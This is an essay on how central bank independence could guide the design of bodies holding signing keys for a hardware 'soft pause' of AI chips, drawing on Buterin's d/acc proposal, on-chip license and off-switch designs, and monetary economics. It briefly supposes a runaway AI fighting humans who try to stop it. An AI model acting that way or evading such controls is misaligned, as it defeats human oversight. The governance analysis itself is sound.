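# Central bank independence as a model for protecting the holders of AI compute keys

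## What is a compute key holder, and what makes a central bank independent?

A compute key holder is a body that holds one of the cryptographic keys needed to authorize AI chips to keep running. Nobody has set one up. The idea comes from a group of proposals for slowing AI in an emergency by controlling its hardware. Training and running the most capable systems takes a great deal of processing power, or "compute", which developers get from very large numbers of specialized chips, so whoever can switch off the chips can slow the work. A central bank manages a country's money, and many countries have passed laws that stop the government from telling it what to do. Economists have spent decades studying how well those laws work. A key holder would come under pressure from governments, companies and armies, so central banks are a natural place to look for protections. However, no published work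 appears to make the comparison in detail, so any lesson drawn from central banks for key holders is an inference that needs to be argued for.

### Buterin's soft pause

The version with three key holders comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His essay *d/acc* (2025) is about speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He discusses the pause in his reply to critics from the AI safety community, who had told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. On that timeline, they argued, building beneficial technologies would be too slow, and somebody would also have to hold back the dangerous ones.

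Buterin's first answer is legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI and also for the companies that deploy and develop it. He would support the hardware lock only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular." The goal would then be the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, by withholding authorization. This temporary cut is the soft pause. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

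In a compute key system, manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but not into consumer devices. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation, would each issue a digital signature authorizing the hardware to run. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key, so the chip can detect forgeries. The hardware would keep running only if all three signatures arrived. Within each of these bodies, the key holders, people called signers would decide whether to sign that week.

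The signatures would also be the same for every machine, and Buterin suggests that the chip could even require cryptographic proof that the bodies had published them on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A signature that unlocks one data center would therefore unlock all of them. Buterin wants this because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt the army of the government that passes it, along with the companies that work closely with that army. Officials can write exemptions into a shutdown order, but they would find it very hard to do so with a signature that works everywhere. It seems to follow that a key holder could not spare its host country's data centers or single out a rival's.

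A "3 of 3" signing threshold means that all three key holders must sign for the chips to run, so a single refusal stops them. With 2 of 3, it takes two refusals. The threshold therefore determines whether one stubborn, captured or absent body can stop the chips alone.

Buterin argues that the scheme would do little harm in normal times, since developers would lose almost nothing from the mere existence of the capability. Limiting it to industrial hardware avoids putting kill switches in laptops, and the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them. Inspectors could check the hardware at random. He also expects compute to stay important as methods change, so a tenfold or hundredfold cut could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast conflict with the humans trying to stop it. He calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a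 laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

Buterin's views have since changed. In December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers, he replied that governments and engineers should build the pause button instead of slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025). By November 2026 he was calling a slowdown in the growth of compute "quite net good", according to Frances's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026). Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a Hebrew news report from July 2026, describes his proposal for slowdown triggers that governments and companies would set in advance, including a global pandemic, a jump in unemployment from automation, and signs that people are losing control of the technology. Development would continue as usual until one of these occurred.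 Key holders could use a similar list to decide when to stop signing.

### The state of the lock

Engineers have worked out the chip's side of this in more detail than the institutional side. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms and describes the most detailed off-switch design, by the researcher James Petrie. It puts thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each guarding essential circuitry. Every block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and only a signed license can top it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its circuitry and the chip fails. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A milder scheme, from the think tank RAND, cuts a chip to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires.

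Neither scheme needs the chip to contact anyone while it computes. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a slow online loop, in which an authority issues or renews a license with a budget and an expiry date, and a fast loop on the chip, which meters the work against that license. The paper calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". Once the hardware is in place, whoever signs the licenses makes the remaining decisions.

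In late 2026 no key-holding body exists, and no AI chip on the market is known to carry the lock it would operate. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, states that the company's products do not and should not have kill switches. Nvidia does offer tracking. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) described a location service that includes no way to shut a chip down. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will make its Fleet Intelligence software, already on more than 100,000 data-center processors, compulsory for specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip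 Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had yet to pass. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government when they suspect diversion. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as a "chip security mechanism" under the committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The reported provisions include no power to shut down a chip.

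Proposals for international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. Their survey deliberately left out proposals that only discuss institutional design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above an agreed size but would not halt all industrial hardware. Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development. He puts a scheme similar to Buterin's, in which several parties must all sign before a large training run starts, in his lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype exists. His open questions include how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. He notes that researchers have suggested dividing the power to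 disable chips among several jurisdictions, but that nobody has designed the arrangement in detail.

Time is a serious problem for the proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to carry them. The total is five and a half to eight years, but Buterin wrote his proposal for a world in which dangerous AI might be five years away. A treaty signed before then would have to rely on blunter tools. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers and using inspectors and satellites to check compliance.

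Some designs avoid weekly signatures. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training. Two of them explained the plan in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. No signer could end such a pause by giving in to pressure, but nobody could end it quickly for good reasons either. If the chips ran only approved models, as one of the two suggests they could, some institution would still have to approve the models.

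### What a central bank does, and why politicians care

A central bank issues the currency and acts as banker to the commercial banks. Its main tool is the short-term interest rate, which it steers by setting the terms on which banks borrow from it or deposit money with it. When it raises the rate, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, people borrow and spend less, and after a year or two prices rise more slowly. Lowering the rate has the opposite effect. In a financial panic, it also lends to sound banks that can't borrow elsewhere.

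Politicians have good reasons to want a say in monetary policy. Cheaper credit tends to help hiring and house prices before it feeds into inflation, and an election may fall in between. Low rates also reduce the interest on the government's own debt, and a government that can order its central bank to buy its bonds can spend without raising taxes. Many legislatures have taken monetary policy out of their own government's control, largely because of what economists call time inconsistency, in which a government benefits from promising stable prices but is later tempted to break that promise. Central bank independence is the resulting legal and practical freedom to set monetary policy without government instruction.

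Central banks usually have more freedom over how to reach an objective (instrument independence) than over what the objective is (goal independence). In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target, currently 2 percent, and since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. The European Central Bank (ECB) has somewhat more freedom, because the EU treaties make price stability its primary objective but the ECB itself defined this as 2 percent inflation. A key holder would presumably be closer to the British model, with states agreeing on the conditions for a pause and the signers judging whether those conditions had been met.

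### Five protections

Fixed terms are the simplest device. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so one president can't ordinarily fill the whole board. Members of the ECB's Executive Board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed, which removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointments.

A long term does little to protect an official if a president can end it over a disagreement, so it usually comes with removal protection. The usual form is for-cause removal, under which an official can lose the post only for a serious stated reason and not over policy. Courts as well as statutes determine how serious that reason must be. US law, for example, lets the president remove a Federal Reserve governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase.

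A narrow mandate protects the decision more than the person. An official whose only task is to keep prices stable can cite that task when refusing a minister, and outsiders can check the inflation figures to see whether the official is doing it. A broader mandate weakens that defense. The Federal Reserve has to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates together, which leaves more room to argue that it has chosen wrongly.

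Transparency makes private pressure harder to hide. Many central banks publish their decisions, votes, minutes and forecasts, so a bank that abruptly changes course when the evidence has not changed is likely to face questions. Transparency also makes the bank answerable. When British inflation is more than one percentage point from target, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why.

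The last protection is financial autonomy. The Federal Reserve pays its costs out of its own income, mostly interest on the securities it holds, and does not ask Congress for an annual budget. A legislature that controls a body's budget can threaten it without changing anyone's term. Central banks earn income by issuing money, but a key holder would earn nothing from its weekly signature. An endowment or a levy on chip sales might fund it instead. Yearly contributions from governments would let those governments pressure the key holder by threatening to withhold money.

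All five can exist on paper and fail in practice, so economists distinguish legal (de jure) independence from actual (de facto) independence. Turkish law gave central bank governors fixed terms, but President Erdoğan removed three of them between July 2019 and March 2021. A central bank can also be more independent in practice than in law. Until 1998 the Bank of Japan worked under a wartime statute that let the finance ministry direct it, yet Japanese inflation in the 1980s was among the lowest in the rich world. Only a record of conduct under pressure shows actual independence. A new key holder would have no such record, so at its founding the states relying on it could judge only its statute and the people it appointed.

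### Two kinds of pressure on a key holder

A key holder could face demands to keep signing when it should stop. These would come from those who lose most in a soft pause: governments that see AI as a source of military or economic strength, companies with idle data centers, investors, and perhaps the public, once services they rely on shut down. To maintain a pause of one to two years, the key holder would have to withhold 52 to 104 weekly signatures in a row, and it could give in during any of those weeks.

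A key holder could also face demands to stop when it should sign. A state that is behind in AI might want everyone's chips to stop for a while, and so might a blackmailer or a government in a trade dispute. Under a 3 of 3 threshold, such a party needs to sway only one key holder. A wrongful stop could do great damage. NVIDIA lists MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its processors, and although the lock would spare consumer hardware, Buterin's essay doesn't settle which of these would count as industrial AI hardware. NVIDIA's main objection to kill switches, that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", is about wrongful stops. Dividing control among three key holders partly answers it, since a thief with one stolen key couldn't keep the chips running through a pause. But if a key holder's own key were lost or destroyed, the chips would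 stop within about a week under 3 of 3, whatever its signers wanted.

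## Why do governments give up control over money, and would the same reason apply to AI chips?

Governments give up control over money mainly because people have good reason to doubt the promises of a government that keeps it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave this argument its standard form, and one of its examples is about flood control. A government doesn't want houses built on a certain flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees there. But people can foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice. They build anyway, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Each of the government's choices is reasonable, but it ends up with houses it doesn't want and a bill for protecting them.

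Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best available choice in every period, given what has already happened and given that later choices will be made the same way. They show that the consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan. The best plan takes into account that people act today based on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. When tomorrow arrives, people have already acted, so the policymaker no longer has a reason to follow that part of the plan. This time inconsistency problem doesn't require policymakers to be "stupid or evil". The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that it arises even when a government wants only what its citizens want.

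### From houses to inflation

In the case of money, wage contracts play the role of the houses. Workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labor costs firms less in real terms, so they hire more and output rises for a while. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of the government's debts. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the American public debt of 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. A government that has promised stable prices can therefore gain by breaking the promise as soon as people have relied on it.

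Economists usually write the problem as a loss, a number that the government wants to keep small:

L = ½π² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

In this formula π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The first term penalizes inflation, and does so more steeply as it rises. In the second term, b is the effect of surprise inflation on output, so b(π − πᵉ) is the output a surprise creates. The extra output politicians want is k, and λ is the weight they put on getting it. They may have decent reasons to want it, since taxes and unemployment benefits can hold work and production below the level people would prefer overall.

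By the time the government chooses π, people have already settled on πᵉ. The government raises inflation until a little more of it would cost as much as the output it buys, which means

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

People understand this and forecast accordingly, so on average π equals πᵉ. The surprise disappears from the equation and leaves

π = λbk

With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, politicians would like output to be 4 percent higher, and each point of surprise inflation raises it by 1 percent. If everyone expected zero inflation, the government would choose about 1.3 percent. If people foresaw that and expected 1.3 percent, the government would choose about 1.8 percent. Inflation settles at 2 percent, where the government has no reason to go further, and output gains nothing because nobody is surprised.

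A binding promise is worth having because it reduces the loss. In this example, the loss is 6 when the government is free to choose and everyone knows it, and 4 when it is bound to zero inflation. It would be about 2.7 if the government could promise zero, be believed, and then cheat. Barro and Gordon found the same ranking in their own model, which has a simpler, linear benefit from surprises. Cheating gives the smallest loss, but it works only if the public can be fooled, and pursuing it leads to the largest loss of the three.

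In a model by Barro and Gordon, concern for its reputation can hold a government to low inflation without any law, but not to zero inflation. A government that cheats loses its credibility for one period, during which people expect the higher inflation rate it would choose without restraint. This punishment comes after the gain from cheating, so an impatient government gives it less weight. If the unrestrained rate is 2 percent and the government values next period's losses at 90 percent of this period's, the lowest sustainable rate is about 0.1 percent. If it values them at only half, the rate is about 0.7 percent. Reputation is therefore the weakest restraint on governments with the shortest horizons, which are also the most likely to cheat.

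### Handing the decision to someone else

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule simple enough that everyone would notice a departure from it. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary rules that took effect only after a two-year delay, which would make it almost impossible to surprise people by changing a rule. But nobody can write a simple rule that covers every emergency. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed instead that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and give that person independence. Economists call this person the conservative central banker.

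In the example, a conservative governor with λ = 0.1 produces an inflation rate of 0.1 × 1 × 4, or 0.4 percent. Average output is no lower than before, because the 2 percent inflation had not raised it.

The drawback is that a conservative governor responds less to shocks. Suppose that oil prices jump after workers and firms have signed their wage contracts, and that output would fall by 3 percent without a policy response. A central bank can soften the fall by temporarily letting inflation rise more than people could have foreseen when they signed. A governor with society's own λ of 0.5 would let inflation rise by 1 point and limit the fall in output to 2 percent. The conservative governor allows only about 0.3 points, and output falls by 2.7 percent. Rogoff found that the ideal governor puts a large but finite weight on inflation. If shocks have a standard deviation of 3 percent of output,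 the best λ in this example is about 0.14, and a governor with λ = 0, who ignores output completely, does worse.

*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) shows how a government could, at least in theory, remove the constant temptation to inflate without changing the response to shocks. The government keeps a governor who shares society's preferences but ties the governor's rewards to realized inflation. In the example, a penalty of 2 units of loss for each point of inflation is just enough to cancel the temptation created by k. The response to shocks stays the same because the penalty per point is the same at every inflation rate.

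| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Inflation after the oil shock | Fall in output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, λ = 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Conservative governor, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Governor under contract, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 2% |

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a suitably low inflation target can have the same effect as paying the governor by results, provided that movements in output don't persist from one period to the next. If society wants 2 percent inflation and the bias is 2 percentage points, a bank told to aim at zero will end up at 2 percent. A conservative governor may still be useful. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider wage-setters who learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts. The bias then varies from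 year to year, and a conservative governor still helps when the governor's contract or target can't remove all of it.

According to the Nobel Prize background paper, the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this literature, as did the discussions about the design of the ECB. It is harder to establish statistically whether the reforms caused the lower inflation that followed.

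### What stops a government from taking control back?

All of these devices assume that the government will leave the arrangement alone. Bennett McCallum objected to this assumption in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). The government that signs Walsh's contract has the same temptation as the central bank. Once people have set their wages, it would like to waive the penalty and benefit from surprise inflation. McCallum wrote that a contract between the two doesn't remove the temptation but "merely" relocates it. His other "fallacy" was the assumption that a central bank without binding commitments must inflate. A bank that understands the problem can choose to keep average inflation low while still responding to recessions.

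Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* answers the relocation argument by examining what a government must do to revoke the delegation. Political institutions can slow renegotiation, reduce what the government gains from it, or prevent it altogether. Changing a central bank law usually requires a vote in parliament, and the ECB's independence rests on treaties that its member states can't change alone. The model suggests that delay should work so well for money because only surprise inflation raises output. If a government spends six months debating whether to abolish its central bank's independence, workers will expect inflation and ask for higher wages long before the vote. This reply seems right where the law is hard to change, but a government with a large majority and no constitutional obstacle may change it fairly easily.

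Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, rejects this whole line of reasoning, arguing that the case for independence fails by its own microeconomic logic. He asks why a selfish politician would ever agree to independence. If only unselfish politicians would, he says, then the countries that adopt it are the ones that don't need it. This is a fair point against versions of the theory that start from selfish politicians. It has less force against Kydland and Prescott, whose government is well-meaning and still gains from restricting its own choices. A selfish politician might also want to restrict the opponent who will hold office next.

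### The commitment argument for a key holder

Applying this argument to compute keys is an inference. The scheme in *d/acc* needs key holders to refuse to sign when the conditions for a soft pause are met. It also needs developers to expect that refusal, or the threat of a pause won't deter them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that crossing an agreed danger line is worth $10 billion to a developer and a year without chips would cost it $40 billion. The threat works if the developer thinks the chance of a pause is above one in four. If it expects governments to talk the signers out of a pause nine times in ten, the expected cost is $4 billion and it will cross the line.

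The flood plain example fits AI chips better than inflation does. Developers who expect leniency will build on that assumption, and so will their customers. Hospitals, payment systems and delivery networks will come to depend on the locked chips, and each of them will make a pause more harmful and giving in easier to defend. Bank rescues follow the same pattern, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* counts prudential regulation, the supervision of banks' safety, among the problem's main examples. Governments promise to let the next failing bank fail, but they find this very hard when the bank is large, and the banks know it. An AI company could seek the same protection by becoming too important to switch off. A key holder that everyone expects to refuse could prevent much of this, since hospitals would then keep backup systems that don't depend on its signature.

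In Buterin's design, one signature unlocks every machine, so a pause stops careful developers along with the reckless one. A company that cares mainly about staying ahead of its rivals would lose a year but keep its lead, so the threat of a pause would probably deter it less than a penalty aimed at it alone. But every developer would have a reason to report a rival that was about to trigger a pause.

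Developers and their customers also need to be able to trust a key holder's promise to keep signing unless the agreed conditions for a pause are met. The Nobel Prize paper gives the example of a government that promises to tax savings lightly. Once people have saved, the capital can't escape, and the government gains most by taxing it heavily. People who foresee this save nothing. Locked chips are a similar investment. After companies have installed them, anyone with influence over a key holder could demand concessions in return for the next signature, and buyers who expected this would look for chips without a lock.

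### One week at a time

*The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) gives another reason for independence, one that doesn't depend on surprises or on clever forecasts by the public. McCallum says the gains from cheaper credit arrive two or three months after the decision, while the inflation follows after a year or two, so policymakers with shorter horizons choose more inflationary policies. He would give the decision to people who can weigh the distant effects properly because they are shielded from daily politics, and have them follow a rule through good times and bad.

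The same reasoning applies to key holders almost unchanged, and the gap between benefit and harm would be much longer than it is with money. A signature keeps data centers running that day. Any harm it might contribute to would come months or years later, if at all, and nobody could trace it to one week's decision. Suppose a full year's pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Each week of the pause then lowers it by about 0.02 points, while causing a loss that every finance minister can see. A patient signer would still weigh the two correctly, because the cost of the pause is also divided by 52. The danger is officials who count this quarter's losses in full and treat a risk that falls after the next election as someone else's problem.

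### Where the model stops fitting

The inflation model depends on governments gaining nothing on average when they give in, but a government that forces a key holder to keep signing gets real computing power even if everyone expected it. This weakens the argument for binding the government, because giving up inflation doesn't reduce output in the model, while a pause has a large cost and somebody has to judge that the reduction in risk is worth it. It also weakens the reply to McCallum. A slow, public revocation defeats the purpose when the government wants a surprise, but a government that wants its data centers back can take six months to revoke the arrangement in public and still get them. Delay would help a key holder mainly by covering the dangerous period. A two-year delay before any change to the pause conditions takes effect, modeled on what Kydland and Prescott suggested to Congress,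 would outlast the pause Buterin has in mind.

Kydland and Prescott also assumed that everyone agrees on the objective and knows what each policy will do, and argued that discretion goes wrong even then. With AI, an official who pressures a signer may sincerely believe that the danger is small. Time inconsistency gives no reason to overrule that official, because it justifies binding a government only against choices that the government itself would have ruled out in advance. The commitment argument therefore covers only those conditions for a pause that states agreed on beforehand. States could agree on those conditions more easily if they could express them as a number, as they can with inflation.

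Reputation would help a key holder much less than it can help a central bank. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government faces the same temptation every period, and people adjust their trust according to what it did last time. A key holder might sign every week for ten years and then face one real decision. Its record until then would show only that it could sign. Short test stops on dates announced in advance would show that the lock worked and might show how well customers coped, but they would provide little evidence of how the signers would behave under pressure from a president. Protection would therefore depend more on the legal arrangements.

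The remedies from monetary economics don't carry over equally well either. States could copy Rogoff by appointing signers who fear an AI catastrophe somewhat more than the public does, which would offset the pressure to keep signing. The drawback would be similar too, because such signers would be slower to restore computing power if, say, an epidemic broke out during the pause and vaccine researchers needed it. A 3 of 3 threshold already lets the most cautious key holder decide for everyone, so appointing very fearful signers to all three bodies would make the system even more cautious. Walsh's contract looks much less useful. It can tie a central bank governor's pay to inflation because statisticians publish inflation every month, but it is hard to reward signers for a catastrophe that didn't happen, and after a real one it may be too late to punish anyone.

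The argument can also be taken too far. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* argues that the time inconsistency literature has encouraged a one-sided view that ignores the risks of giving central bankers as much discretion as possible. Kydland and Prescott wanted less discretion for everybody, and a signer who may stop the world's AI chips on personal judgment has a great deal of it. Their reasoning supports a key holder that applies published conditions independently, but not one that is free to invent them.

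McCallum's question of who guards the arrangement takes a different form when there are three key holders. If all three are withholding their signatures under 3 of 3, a government that seized the key on its territory would get only one signature, and the chips would stay off until the other two holders signed. If only one holder had refused, seizing that holder's key would be enough. A government might also try to replace the locked chips. Ansari estimates that it would take about four years for enough locked chips to come into use, which suggests that replacing them would also be slow, at least if manufacturers had built the lock so that no software update could remove it. The time it takes to make hardware could then protect the arrangement as treaties protect the ECB, and a parliament couldn't shorten it by passing a law.

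## Do countries with independent central banks really get better results?

Among rich countries, those whose laws give the central bank more independence have usually had lower inflation, and their growth doesn't seem to have been slower as a result. It is much less certain that the laws caused the low inflation. In poorer countries, economists have found little connection between the wording of the law and inflation. These studies are relevant to key holders, even though inflation itself isn't, because they are the largest body of evidence on whether writing independence into law changes what governments do.

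### Scoring a law

Economists compare countries by turning their central bank laws into scores. In 1991 Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini scored political independence (who appoints the board, and how far the government takes part in its decisions) separately from economic independence, which depends on whether the bank has to finance the government's debt. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built the index that much later work has followed. They read the laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and marked each one between 0 and 1 on sixteen features. One feature is the rule for dismissing the governor:

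| Legal rule on dismissal | Score |
|---|---|
| No provision for dismissal | 1.00 |
| Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.83 |
| At the discretion of the central bank's board | 0.67 |
| At the legislature's discretion | 0.50 |
| Legislature may dismiss unconditionally | 0.33 |
| At the executive's discretion | 0.17 |
| Executive may dismiss unconditionally | 0.00 |

Limits on the bank's lending to the government make up half of the overall score. Four equally weighted features concerning the governor make up a fifth, so the rules on dismissal count for 5 percent. A country that used to let its president dismiss the governor at will, and now requires a reason unrelated to policy, would raise its score by only about 0.04. In the 1980s West Germany scored 0.69, the United States 0.48, Britain 0.27 and Japan 0.18.

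The scores look more exact than they are. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) cites Gabriel Mangano's comparison of the 1991 and 1992 indices for the seventeen countries that appear in both. He found that about a third of the scores on the indices' nine common criteria raised real problems of interpretation. In nearly 60 percent of the countries, the two teams disagreed about whether the central bank could legally buy new debt directly from the government. Later researchers have scored more countries and more recent years, and a dataset by Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade covers 102 countries.

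### The evidence from rich countries

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) is the best-known comparison. It covered sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and found that countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. It found little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. A textbook chart of the data, Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, plots average inflation from 1955 to 1988 against independence, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe the correlation as nearly perfect.

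It is a little surprising that they found no downside, because in Rogoff's model a governor who especially dislikes inflation does less to soften shocks, so output should swing more. With only sixteen countries, a modest effect of that kind could easily go unnoticed. The averages also leave out the output lost in bringing inflation down once it has risen. When Acemoglu and colleagues presented their paper, the economist Benjamin Friedman pointed out that this loss tends to be larger in countries with more independent central banks. If independence worked by making a bank's promises believable, wages would adjust quickly and the loss should be smaller.

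Cukierman and colleagues also found lower inflation where the law gave central banks more independence, at least in the 21 industrial countries in their sample. They estimated that a country with West Germany's score would have inflation about 3 percentage points lower than one with Japan's. But both countries averaged 3 percent in the 1980s, so the estimate describes a tendency with large exceptions. Limits on lending to the government accounted for the entire result, and the rules on the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant.

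In the 51 developing countries, the legal score had no relation to inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-average scores and some of the highest inflation in the sample. How often governors changed predicted inflation in these countries much better than the legal score did. Cukierman and colleagues also asked monetary specialists how their central banks worked in practice, for example whether the limits on lending were tight and who won when the bank and the government disagreed. Among the 22 countries with enough data, the specialists' answers predicted inflation, but the legal score didn't.

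### Did the laws cause the low inflation?

Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron argued in 1997 that even the correlation among rich countries weakens once the comparison accounts for other differences between them, such as their openness to trade and the size of their government deficits. Crowe and Meade, using newer data, did not reproduce the earlier correlations. Many samples also mix years before and after 1971. Until then, most Western countries had agreed to keep their currencies at fixed exchange rates, which left their central banks little freedom whatever their statutes allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review written for the US Congress, criticizes this mixing.

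A more basic worry is that low inflation might lead to central bank independence, or that both might have a common cause. Voters who hate inflation will probably elect governments that keep prices stable, and those governments will also be happy to pass a strong central bank law. In that case the law is a result of voters' dislike of inflation, and repealing it might change little. The economist Adam Posen made a similar argument about banks and other financial firms that oppose inflation. The timing of reforms isn't random either. Governments often act after a bout of high inflation that might have ended anyway, or because neighboring countries have already done the same.

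Inflation can also weaken a central bank. Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries, high inflation in one decade predicted more frequent changes of governor in the next, which in turn predicted more inflation. A central bank that has visibly failed has fewer defenders when a minister wants to overrule it.

### When does a new law work?

Cukierman and colleagues open their article with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and puts it on a high shelf, but each time Toad points out that they could still get to the cookies. Central bank laws have the same weakness when the people they restrict can ignore or repeal them.

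Acemoglu and colleagues set out to find where such laws make a difference. They began with a small model of a politician and a lobby that gains from inflation, such as a group of firms that live on cheap state credit. The lobby offers the politician money in return for inflation. In slightly simplified notation, they end up with an inflation rate of

π = a − (wh + r)/(1 − w)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here a is the lobby's gain from the first point of inflation, and h is the harm that each point does to citizens. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how far elections, courts and other checks force the politician to care about that harm. A central bank law adds r, the extra trouble that the politician must go to for each point of inflation. The lobby has to pay enough to make up for both the harm and the trouble, and it has to pay more when w is high because a closely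 watched politician can make less use of the money.

With a = 10, h = 10, and a law that raises r from 0 to 2, the model gives these results:

| Checks on the politician (w) | Inflation before the law | Inflation after the law | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A law making the central bank independent does most where politicians face some checks, but not strong ones. A politician who faces no checks puts up with the extra trouble the law causes and still produces most of the inflation. Where checks are strong, politicians weren't producing inflation before the law, so it has nothing to fix.

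To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues followed 52 countries from 1972 to 2005 and recorded the year of any major reform that made a country's central bank more independent. Forty countries passed one. They compared each country with its own past, after removing changes that affected all countries in the same year, so that lasting differences between countries such as Germany and Peru would not distort the results. They measured the strength of checks with the Polity IV dataset's rating of constraints on the executive, which runs from 1 to 7. Eight countries had weak constraints, twenty-five had medium constraints and nineteen had strong ones.

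Across all 52 countries, reform had no statistically significant effect on inflation. Among those that reformed, inflation fell by about 24 percentage points in countries with medium constraints, measured at the sample's average inflation of 58 percent, and essentially did not change in countries with weak or strong constraints. A few hyperinflations raised that average, and the median was only 8 percent. In versions of the test that allowed for delayed effects, inflation also fell in some weakly constrained countries, and the difference between the weak and medium groups was often too small to be sure of.

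In his comment on these results, Alberto Alesina, whose 1993 paper had helped make the case for independence, was not convinced. When he removed Argentina from the full sample, the main effects were no longer statistically significant. When he moved a few countries from the medium group to the weak one, reform seemed to work in the weak group instead.

David Romer, the other commentator, found that in 34 of the 40 countries that reformed, inflation relative to the world average showed no clear change afterward or rose a little. It clearly fell in Argentina, Mongolia, Nicaragua, Peru, Turkey and Uruguay. All six were in the medium-constraint group, which would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the study had averaged each country's constraints over more than thirty years, and Romer thought only the constraints around the time of the reform should matter. At that time, Turkey,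 Uruguay and Mongolia had the highest possible rating and Peru had a very low one, which leaves only Argentina and Nicaragua in the medium group. Argentina had also tied its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, which could by itself explain the fall in its inflation.

Dating the reforms by when the laws were passed may also hide effects in the strongly constrained countries, where the law may have only formalized a change that had already happened. Michael Woodford noted that Britain and Sweden probably made their most important anti-inflation changes in 1992, several years before their new central bank laws. Justin Wolfers noted that Australia's central bank was independent in practice before it was independent in law.

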